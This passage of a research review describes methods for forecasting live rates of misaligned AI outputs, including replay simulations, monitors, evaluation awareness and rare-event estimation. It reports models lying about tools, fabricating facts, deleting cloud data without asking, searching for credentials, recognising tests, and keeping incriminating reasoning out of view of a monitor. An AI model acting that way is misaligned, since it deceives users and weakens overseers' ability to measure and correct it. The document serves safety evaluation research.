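The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because it mostly reflects differences between categories. GPT-5.4's live rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 replies, so any forecast that put the common categories high and the rare ones low would correlate well with them. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation has a correlation of about 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's live rates as the forecast gives about 0.87. Both methods have a median error of about 1.5. The table shows rates for some of the categories,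 in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most useful for predicting the rate of lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. It predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but that rate rose.

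### What the registered tests found

The researchers registered their hypotheses and scoring rule before they looked at GPT-5.4's live data. If $\theta$ is the live rate in a category and $p$ is the forecast, the loss is

$$-\theta \ln p - (1-\theta)\ln(1-p).$$

The loss is smallest when $p = \theta$ and is large when a forecaster predicts a very low rate for something that turns out to be common.

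The main hypothesis was that the simulation would have a lower average loss than the previous model's live rates. The data didn't support it (p = 0.66). The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. A few common categories largely determined the result. The simulation's disadvantage on fabricated facts almost exactly offset its large advantage on lying about tools, and it also did much worse on calculator hacking.

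The second hypothesis concerned Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's test built from live prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers turned its scores into forecasts by fitting a curve for each category to the scores and live rates of three earlier models. The simulation had a lower average loss than these forecasts across the nine categories where both methods apply (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result is not confirmatory.

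The p-value for this comparison changed as the researchers revised their analysis. Forecasts registered before GPT-5.4's release gave p = 0.13. After the release, but before anyone on the team had seen the live results, the researchers improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, which gave p = 0.006. After seeing the results, they found and corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts, which raised the value to 0.047. They also found that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting this raised the p-value for the main hypothesis from 0.20 to 0.66. Both corrections made OpenAI's method look worse, and the paper reports the results at every stage.

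Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation did better where rates changed most. It predicted the live rate more accurately than the previous model's rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Some of this contrast is automatic, because the error from using the previous rate as a prediction equals the size of the change. Also, no one knows before a release which categories will change by that much.

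A third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misalignment in more than about 3 per 100,000 replies. The audit of live conversations found none. Treating this as confirmation assumes that the audit detects every type that appears at least ten times in its sample. The evidence for that assumption is one retrospective case, in which an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found calculator hacking before the model's release.

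### Gaps between test rates and live rates

OpenAI has both test scores and live counts for the same models, so the study can show how much the two differ. The table compares GPT-5.4's unsafe rate on Challenging Prompts with its rate in live traffic.

| Category | Test rate | Live rate per 100,000 | Test rate ÷ live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
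| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 276 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single factor converts the test rates into live-traffic rates. Dividing every test rate by 300 would give a reasonable estimate for harassment, but it would overestimate violence by a factor of four and underestimate sexual content by a factor of five. The test found no unsafe outputs in two categories where they occurred in live traffic.

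A separate factor for each category doesn't solve the problem, because the factors change from model to model. For hate, the test rate was about 1,030 times the live rate for GPT-5, 420 times for GPT-5.1 and 120 times for GPT-5.2. The curves fitted to earlier models allow for some change, but they still gave 0.7 per 100,000 for non-violent wrongdoing, when the live rate was 11.4 and the simulation gave 12.0. But the curves came closer than the simulation for harassment, self-harm and violence.

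### Predicting the direction of a change

A release decision may depend less on the exact rate than on whether the new model is safer than the old one. Both methods can predict this for 27 comparisons in the study, covering nine categories in each of three model changes.

| Comparisons | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Live rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
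| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Seven out of 13 is close to what coin tosses would give. Three of the six misses were in extremism, where no model failed on any test prompt, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Excluding those three cases, the test was right in 7 of 10 and the simulation in 9 of 10.

In the 13 larger changes, the simulation was right and the test wrong five times, and the reverse never happened (McNemar's exact test, p ≈ 0.06). Across all 27 comparisons, only the simulation was right six times and only the test was right twice (p ≈ 0.29). This evidence favours the simulation but is not conclusive, because the samples are small and several comparisons involve the same category.

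Ranking models by an adversarial test can still mislead. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the unsafe rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the test but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in live traffic. The test rate also rose while the live rate fell when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2. Regression to the mean can't easily explain these mismatches, because choosing prompts on which old models failed should make a new model look better.

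Scoring can also make a model look less safe than it is. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the unsafe rate for hate on Challenging Prompts rises from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and attributed the score to requests to translate text with disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations.

The simulation predicts whether a rate will rise or fall by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models, which can cancel an error common to both. For self-harm, GPT-5.2 had a live rate of 5.0 per 100,000 and a simulated rate of 6.2. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 5.5, so comparing the two simulated rates correctly predicted a fall, while comparing 5.5 with GPT-5.2's live rate would have predicted a rise. GPT-5.4's live rate was 3.7. In other categories, comparing two simulated rates did worse than comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old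 model's live rate. Both methods got 20 of 27 directions right, so the cancellation brought no overall gain here.

All these comparisons are between successive models. The study doesn't test whether Challenging Prompts would correctly rank two serving conditions of one model, which usually differ less than successive models do.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from ChatGPT or because users change what they ask. Williams and colleagues separate the two by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment:

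$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} .$$

The first factor on the right measures the effect of changing only the conversations, with the same model and environment. The second compares simulated with live behaviour on conversations from the same deployment, so it measures the effect of the environment. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

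The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. This implies that the environment made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because a company can improve its software more easily than it can predict its users. But all four models belong to one series, and the researchers warn that a model with very different abilities could change what people ask for.

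Rates also drift while a model is in service. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. In the most variable quarter of categories, it varied more between models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during this period, so users weren't the only source of drift. Sampling the most recent conversations may reduce the error, but a small predicted difference between two models could easily disappear within weeks.

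### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replay is harder when a model acts through software tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has a second language model imitate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the imitating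 model and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so another judge might notice differences that this one missed. As a more direct check, they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself and found rates of misaligned behaviour similar to the real ones.

### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has published safety work using replay since at least December 2025, when *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* described an earlier version of the method. That post shares three authors with the 2026 study, which uses refined versions of the post's misalignment categories.

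OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published on the day of the model's release in April 2026, includes forecasts based on GPT-5.4 conversations. One is that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially break the harassment policy. The forecasts don't account for the filters and other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expects fewer violations in actual use. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

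One of these biases may affect comparisons too. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricates facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI believes that removing personal details from the conversations may create false positives in this category, possibly at different rates for the two models.

The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra uses replay mainly for a comparison. OpenAI ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53% (approximate 95% interval 30% to 69%, if the two counts are independent). Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. OpenAI treats the results as a signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ.

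The fall is too large to be chance, but some of it could come from the scoring. The monitor scores misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor's detection rate for severe misbehaviour were less than half as high for Astra as for Sol, the whole difference could disappear.

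### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may make the model behave better than it would with real users. Replay should reduce this awareness because the prompts are real.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model to classify whole conversations as tests or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it).

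| Measure | Traditional tests | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the live rate. For example, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests. The first measure shows only that a model can recognize a test when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The other two show what the model wrote while working, so they are better evidence that awareness of being tested could affect its behaviour.

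Training can make a model more aware of being tested even when it isn't trained on alignment tests. In a post on metagaming, OpenAI reports that a version of its o3 model mentioned being in an alignment test in 2% of such tests early in one phase of training and in 20.6% later, although it wasn't trained on these tests during that phase. A model's written reasoning may also stop showing this awareness. In one test environment, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% after further training, and OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking this way or only stopped writing it down.

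Whether awareness cancels in a comparison depends on how similar it is under the two conditions. Suppose a model recognizes a share $a$ of test prompts, and recognition multiplies its unsafe rate by $s$. If it recognizes risky and harmless prompts equally often, its measured rate is $m = r(1 - a + as)$, where $r$ is the rate without recognition. The measured ratio is then

$$\frac{m_B}{m_A} = \frac{r_B}{r_A} \times \frac{1 - a_B + a_B s_B}{1 - a_A + a_A s_A} .$$

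If $a$ and $s$ are the same under A and B, the last factor is 1 and the ratio is correct. The absolute rates and the difference between them are still wrong, and the difference is too small when recognition makes the model safer. The condition probably holds for the same model run at two batch sizes, but it may not hold for a new system prompt, which can itself look like part of a test.

Different models often do not meet the condition. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of its samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. If recognising a test prevented every unsafe output, and the two models were equally unsafe when they did not recognise one, Astra's measured unsafe-output rate would be 19% lower than GPT-5.5's. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests, which ran for only three days, were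 not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Comparing a model before and after safety training raises the same problem. OpenAI reports that one kind of training cut o3's covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%, but says that the model's greater awareness of being tested may have confounded the results. Under the same assumptions, awareness would have to rise from zero to about 97% to explain the whole fall, so it more plausibly explains only part.

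In the replayed coding tasks, awareness was too rare to explain much of Astra's advantage. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. Even if awareness had prevented all severe misbehaviour in the tasks where it appeared, the formula would reduce Astra's advantage only from 53% to about 50%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed awareness, the advantage was about 57%. Neither calculation can account for awareness that a model doesn't write down.

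Awareness can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges, where it took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, $s$ is above 1 and the test overstates the danger. The institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their limits. It is running further experiments.

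### What outsiders can check

OpenAI developed this method, chose the categories, supplied the scorer and checked the forecasts against its private data. Outsiders can recalculate results from the published rates, such as the correlations for GPT-5.4, but they can't inspect the conversations or repeat the live counts. Press coverage hasn't provided an independent check either. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the directional scores of 92% and 54% but doesn't mention that the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate than the previous model's rates.

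Outside auditors can replay public conversations instead. In the largest test of this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the final reply in 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, significantly more often than chance (p = 0.0025).

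Some errors are much larger than these averages suggest. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extend the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The forecasts have a correlation of 0.65 with live rates, and 95% of them are within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a live rate of 1 or 100. Errors were about 37 times as large in six categories related to agents' work as in the others. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, so it contains little of that kind of work.

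External auditors also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which helps a scorer recognize deception. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the scorer, the average error across the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Public conversations do allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their users' private chats. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge them. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, which uses invented conversations. For those models, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.973). Petri tests for rarer and more serious misbehaviour, so the agreement could mean that the WildChat results reflect a general tendency to misbehave.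 Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that ordinary failures may drive both scores.

Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so it could have the same bias. They had no live rates for the other companies' models to check the results against.

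## What can be said about unsafe outputs too rare to appear in a test?

An unsafe output that occurs once in 10 million responses would appear about 100 times a day in a service that sends a billion responses a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 30 million independent samples without a failure to rule out a rate of one in 10 million with 95% confidence. At that rate, a test of 100,000 prompts, Kaur's practical maximum, would have a 99% chance of producing no such failure. The roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations in OpenAI's replay study would have a 93% chance of containing none.

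Researchers have therefore tried to estimate such rates without waiting for failures to occur. Some extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure. Others deliberately make failures more common, then correct the estimate for the increase.

### Rare prompts and rare samples

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model's response to prompt $x$ is unsafe, and $P(x)$ the share of live traffic that consists of that prompt. The live rate is

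$$r = \sum_x P(x)\,p(x).$$

A rate of one in 10 million can arise because one prompt in 10 million fails every time, or because every prompt fails once in 10 million responses. In the first case, sampling more responses to the same test prompts doesn't help, so the evaluator needs different prompts. In the second, a single prompt would be sufficient if she could sample it enough times. The rate is also less stable in the first case, because anyone who finds a failing prompt can share it and quickly raise the rate.

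Wu and Hilton (2024) began the work on this problem in language models with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which studied rare prompts. They generated random inputs from eight artificial distributions and asked how often a small model would produce a particular token. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each input either produces the token or doesn't. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

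One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having searched. The other records the model's internal state on ordinary inputs and extrapolates. In the most elaborate version of the second, Wu and Hilton split each recorded state into two parts and pair every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both groups beat ordinary sampling. Searching was the more accurate, but it fails if it finds no input that produces the token.

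Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happens for the rarest tokens, so the estimate is zero. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate rare events, because it treats the two parts as independent when they may not be. Parulekar and Liu's own method often did best when underestimates and overestimates were about equally bad, but the recombination method could do better when underestimates were much worse, because it errs high.

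In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to current commercial models, using only the models' replies. They generate prompts from a fixed random process, keep those with the most severe replies, then explore similar prompts and repeat with a higher severity threshold. If one prompt in ten passes each of three successive thresholds and 20% of the last group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. The method needs as few as 200 replies. However, the prompts are artificial, and the behaviours they test are excessive length and repetition, which waste computing power but don't break a safety rule. They describe their results as "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

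### Many prompts fail occasionally

Real prompts often lie between the two extremes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five models, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times with random word choice. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 random replies |
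|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the scorer, which was another language model. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests that never drew a harmful reply would still get at least one flag. The general finding is still plausible, because random word choice gives a model many chances to start an answer it would usually refuse. A test with one greedy reply per prompt can't detect such failures.

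### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call $p(x)$ the elicitation probability of a prompt. It carries more information than a safe or unsafe label, because two prompts that both get a safe reply may have failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

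They first convert each probability to a score,

$$\psi(x) = -\ln(-\ln p(x)),$$

which rises as $p(x)$ rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution. Under this assumption, if $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$, then for high scores

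$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b ,$$

where $a$ is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and reversing the conversion gives the corresponding probability:

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}} .$$

(The published formula for $Q_\psi(n)$ has the wrong sign in front of $b$.) Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore multiplies $-\ln Q_p(n)$ by the same factor.

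For example, suppose the fitted line gives a probability of $10^{-6}$ for the worst prompt in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and it should shrink by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to about 2.7 at 10,000 prompts and 1.8 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about 1.7%, although no prompt in the test had a probability close to that.

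Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities: the worst prompt's probability, the share of prompts above a chosen probability, and the chance of at least one unsafe output if each prompt gets one reply. They checked the forecasts with 100,000 model-written prompts for each of several kinds of dangerous request, using 100 to 1,000 of them to predict results for up to 500,000 draws. The table gives their average errors as factors, alongside those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

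| Quantity | Error, top-ten method | Error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt's probability | 50-fold | 230-fold |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one unsafe output | 20-fold | 330-fold |

The forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the 50-fold average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the worst prompt's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it more often overestimated the risk.

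In most of these tests, the unsafe output was one particular sentence or keyword, because the model's probability of producing a fixed text can be computed in a single calculation. Such a test misses every other way of giving the same dangerous answer. A smaller test sampled whole replies instead, and its average error for the worst prompt was a factor of only about 1.5. The forecasts also did well with ordinary system prompts and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, with an average error of five percentage points in the worst prompt's probability. However, a model's choice between two options may not reflect what it would do in practice.

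The method assumes that the test prompts and the live prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues don't study what happens when the distributions differ. They also extrapolate over no more than about three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six, using a line still fitted to ten points.

Later work has built on this forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of their worst behaviour on a larger set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates the probability of any harmful reply instead of the probability of the fixed sentence. It used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results. But the split was random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both parts, and the second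 part was little more than twice the size of the first.

### Sampling from a less safe model

To estimate these probabilities with fewer replies, the same paper uses importance sampling, the technique that reweights test prompts to match live traffic. Here it reweights replies to a single prompt. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the pattern of internal activity associated with refusals. They sample replies from the unsafe version, which produces harmful ones much more often, and weight each reply by how likely it was under the original model:

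$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h_i .$$

Here $p(y_i)$ and $q(y_i)$ are the probabilities of reply $y_i$ under the original and unsafe versions, and $h_i$ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose only two possible replies to a prompt are harmful. The original model gives the first with probability 2 in 100,000 and the second with probability 8 in 100,000, so its true probability of giving a harmful reply is 1 in 10,000. An evaluator draws 1,000 replies from the unsafe version.

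| Reply | Original | Unsafe version | Weight | Expected count | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 100 | 0.00002 |
| Second | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 400 | 0.00008 |
| Total | 0.0001 | 0.5 | | 500 | 0.0001 |

The estimate should fall within about 6% of the true value. A sample of 1,000 replies from the original model would have a 90% chance of containing no harmful reply. Matching the estimate's precision with such a sample would take about 10 million replies.

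The actual reduction in replies needed is far smaller, because a real model can give a harmful answer in many ways and the weights vary widely. The paper reports that its method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The check used 10,000 ordinary replies per prompt and left out prompts where none of those was harmful, so it can't confirm much smaller estimates, such as the paper's figure of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

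The unsafe version can also give harmful replies in the wrong proportions. Suppose it gives the first harmful reply half the time but the second only once in 1,000. The second reply then has a weight of 0.08 and a 37% chance of never appearing among 1,000 samples. When it doesn't appear, the estimate is about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true value. The 500 or so harmful replies in the sample all have similar weights, so nothing looks wrong.

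Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express this problem as a formula for the estimate's variance. If $\mu$ is the true probability and $r_q$ is how often the unsafe version fails, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r_q}{r_q} + \frac{\chi^2}{r_q}\right],$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the mix of failures under the unsafe version differs from the mix under the original. In the table's example, $\chi^2$ is zero and the standard error is about 3% of the true value. With the poorly matched unsafe version, $\chi^2$ is about 320 and the standard error is about 80%, even though both versions fail half the time.

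Their method trains the unsafe version by changing its parameters, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. For events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used for training. The researchers chose simple events, such as the appearance of a particular token, because they could measure the true probabilities independently. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights can't prove that the unsafe version covers failures nobody has seen.

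Liu and colleagues use only the original model, without an unsafe version. They generate many replies at once, pause at intervals, and copy the unfinished replies that look most likely to become harmful while dropping some of the others. If 2 of 100 unfinished replies look dangerous, the method might expand them to 50 and give each a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If five of those 50 end harmfully, they would add 0.002 to the estimate. Choosing the wrong replies to copy makes the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers another way to explore unusual replies, but Yang and colleagues found that it never reached those of their test events whose verified probabilities were below about 1 in 100,000.

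The methods that use an unsafe version need the model's weights, and Liu and colleagues also use its internal activity to choose which replies to copy. A developer has this access, but an outside evaluator usually has it only for models with published weights.

### From an estimated probability to a live rate

Each method gives an absolute probability for a stated prompt or distribution of prompts. An evaluator still needs to know $P(x)$ to calculate the live rate, and none of the methods provides it.

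Small differences in wording make this gap especially wide for rare outputs. The estimated rate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 was for a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. For one rewording, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. If these estimates are right and only one in a million people who asked the question used the second wording, that wording would still produce 300 times as many unsafe outputs as the first, so even an accurate estimate for the first wording would be almost no help in estimating the total.

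Rare failures on ordinary requests also matter, as in the earlier chatbot example. Importance sampling could in principle estimate how often they occur, but the paper on tail risks tested its method mostly on harmful requests and on 20 leading questions each for flattery and invented facts. It leaves estimates for realistic safe prompts to future work, partly because typical safe prompts produce failures too rarely for ordinary sampling to check the estimates.

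An operator who tried to solve both problems by applying Jones and colleagues' forecast to a random sample of live prompts could badly underestimate what a larger number of harmful requests would do. If harmful requests are 0.1% of traffic, a sample of 1,000 prompts would include only about one, so ordinary requests would supply most of the ten highest scores used to fit the forecast's line. It would be safer to forecast each kind of request separately and then weight the results by traffic share, which the operator would have to measure.

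### Comparisons with very few failures

Comparing two serving conditions requires observed failures, just as estimating an absolute rate does. McNemar's exact test uses only the flips, meaning prompts that fail under one condition but not the other. Even if every flip goes the same way, five give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03, so significance at the 5% level takes at least six. Suppose condition A fails on one prompt in 10 million, and B fails on the same prompts plus as many others. An evaluator would need to run about 79 million prompts under both conditions for an 80% chance of at least six flips, and so of a significant result. If A and B failed at these same rates but on entirely different prompts, she would need roughly 235 million.

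A paired test with no flips limits how much the two unsafe rates can differ, because the difference can't exceed the flip rate. If a million independent prompts produce no flips, the rule of three puts the flip rate below 3 in a million. For prompts like those tested, B could still produce up to 3,000 more unsafe outputs than A per billion responses.

Pairing also loses its precision advantage when failures come from rare random samples of the model's output. If every prompt has a one-in-10-million chance of failing under each condition, the chance that a given prompt fails under both is one in 100 trillion. Almost every failure is then a flip, occurring under one condition but not the other, even if the conditions are identical. Greedy decoding would remove these chance flips, but it would also hide the failures the evaluator wants to count.

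She can avoid waiting for flips by comparing estimated probabilities instead of labels. For a given prompt, she can draw one set of replies from an unsafe version and weight it twice, once for each condition:

$$\frac{\hat p_B}{\hat p_A} = \frac{\sum_i h_i\,p_B(y_i)/q(y_i)}{\sum_i h_i\,p_A(y_i)/q(y_i)} .$$

In the earlier example with two harmful replies, suppose compression doubles the probability of the second reply and leaves the first unchanged. The total probability of a harmful reply rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.8 in 10,000. With 1,000 replies from the well-matched unsafe version, the estimated ratio would usually fall between 1.76 and 1.84, because chance variation in the total number of harmful replies cancels out of the ratio. With ordinary sampling, she would need about 340,000 replies per condition for an 80% chance of detecting that the probabilities differ at all.

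This calculation assumes that the unsafe version produces the failures of both conditions often enough to sample them. An unsafe version built from the original model might almost never produce a failure that only the compressed copy has. The evaluator also needs accurate token probabilities under each condition. If the probability of every token in a 300-token reply were 1% too high, the reply's weight would be about 20 times too high. The ratio applies to one prompt, so to extend it to live traffic, the evaluator must again either assume it is the same for all prompts or know the traffic mix. The paper on tail risks applied importance sampling to separate models, not to two serving conditions of one model, so it provides no direct evidence of how well this would work.

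The published comparisons give mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer of the 313 requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few attempts per request, but to more of them after about 1,000 attempts. Eshra and colleagues can compare models on identical artificial prompts, but their estimates vary substantially with the process that generates the prompts. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to predict which of two models would write more effective attack prompts on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the true probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100, a far larger difference than an operator would usually expect between two serving conditions.

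## Can live measurements turn a comparison into an absolute rate, and when is one needed?

An operator who has measured the live unsafe-output rate under condition A can estimate the live rate under condition B by multiplying the measured rate by the B-to-A ratio from a controlled comparison. The estimate is right only if the ratio is the same in live traffic as in the test. The operator needs an absolute rate when a decision depends on how many unsafe outputs users will receive. A comparison may be enough if the operator only needs to block changes that raise the rate.

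### Measuring a live rate

The operator starts with a random sample of responses from live traffic. A scorer rates how likely each one is to be unsafe, and she sorts the responses into groups by score. People then review some responses from every group, chosen at random, with a larger share from the high-scoring groups, where unsafe outputs are more common. To undo this uneven selection, she weights each group by its size:

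$$\hat r = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\cdot\frac{u_g}{n_g} .$$

$N$ is the number of responses in the whole sample, and $N_g$ is the number in group $g$. People review $n_g$ of the responses in group $g$ and label $u_g$ of those reviewed unsafe. A sample of a million responses from the chatbot in the earlier examples might give these results.

| Score | Responses | Reviewed | Labelled unsafe | Estimated unsafe |
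|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 1,250 | 56 | 224 |
| Medium | 45,000 | 4,500 | 2 | 20 |
| Low | 950,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,750 | 58 | 244 |

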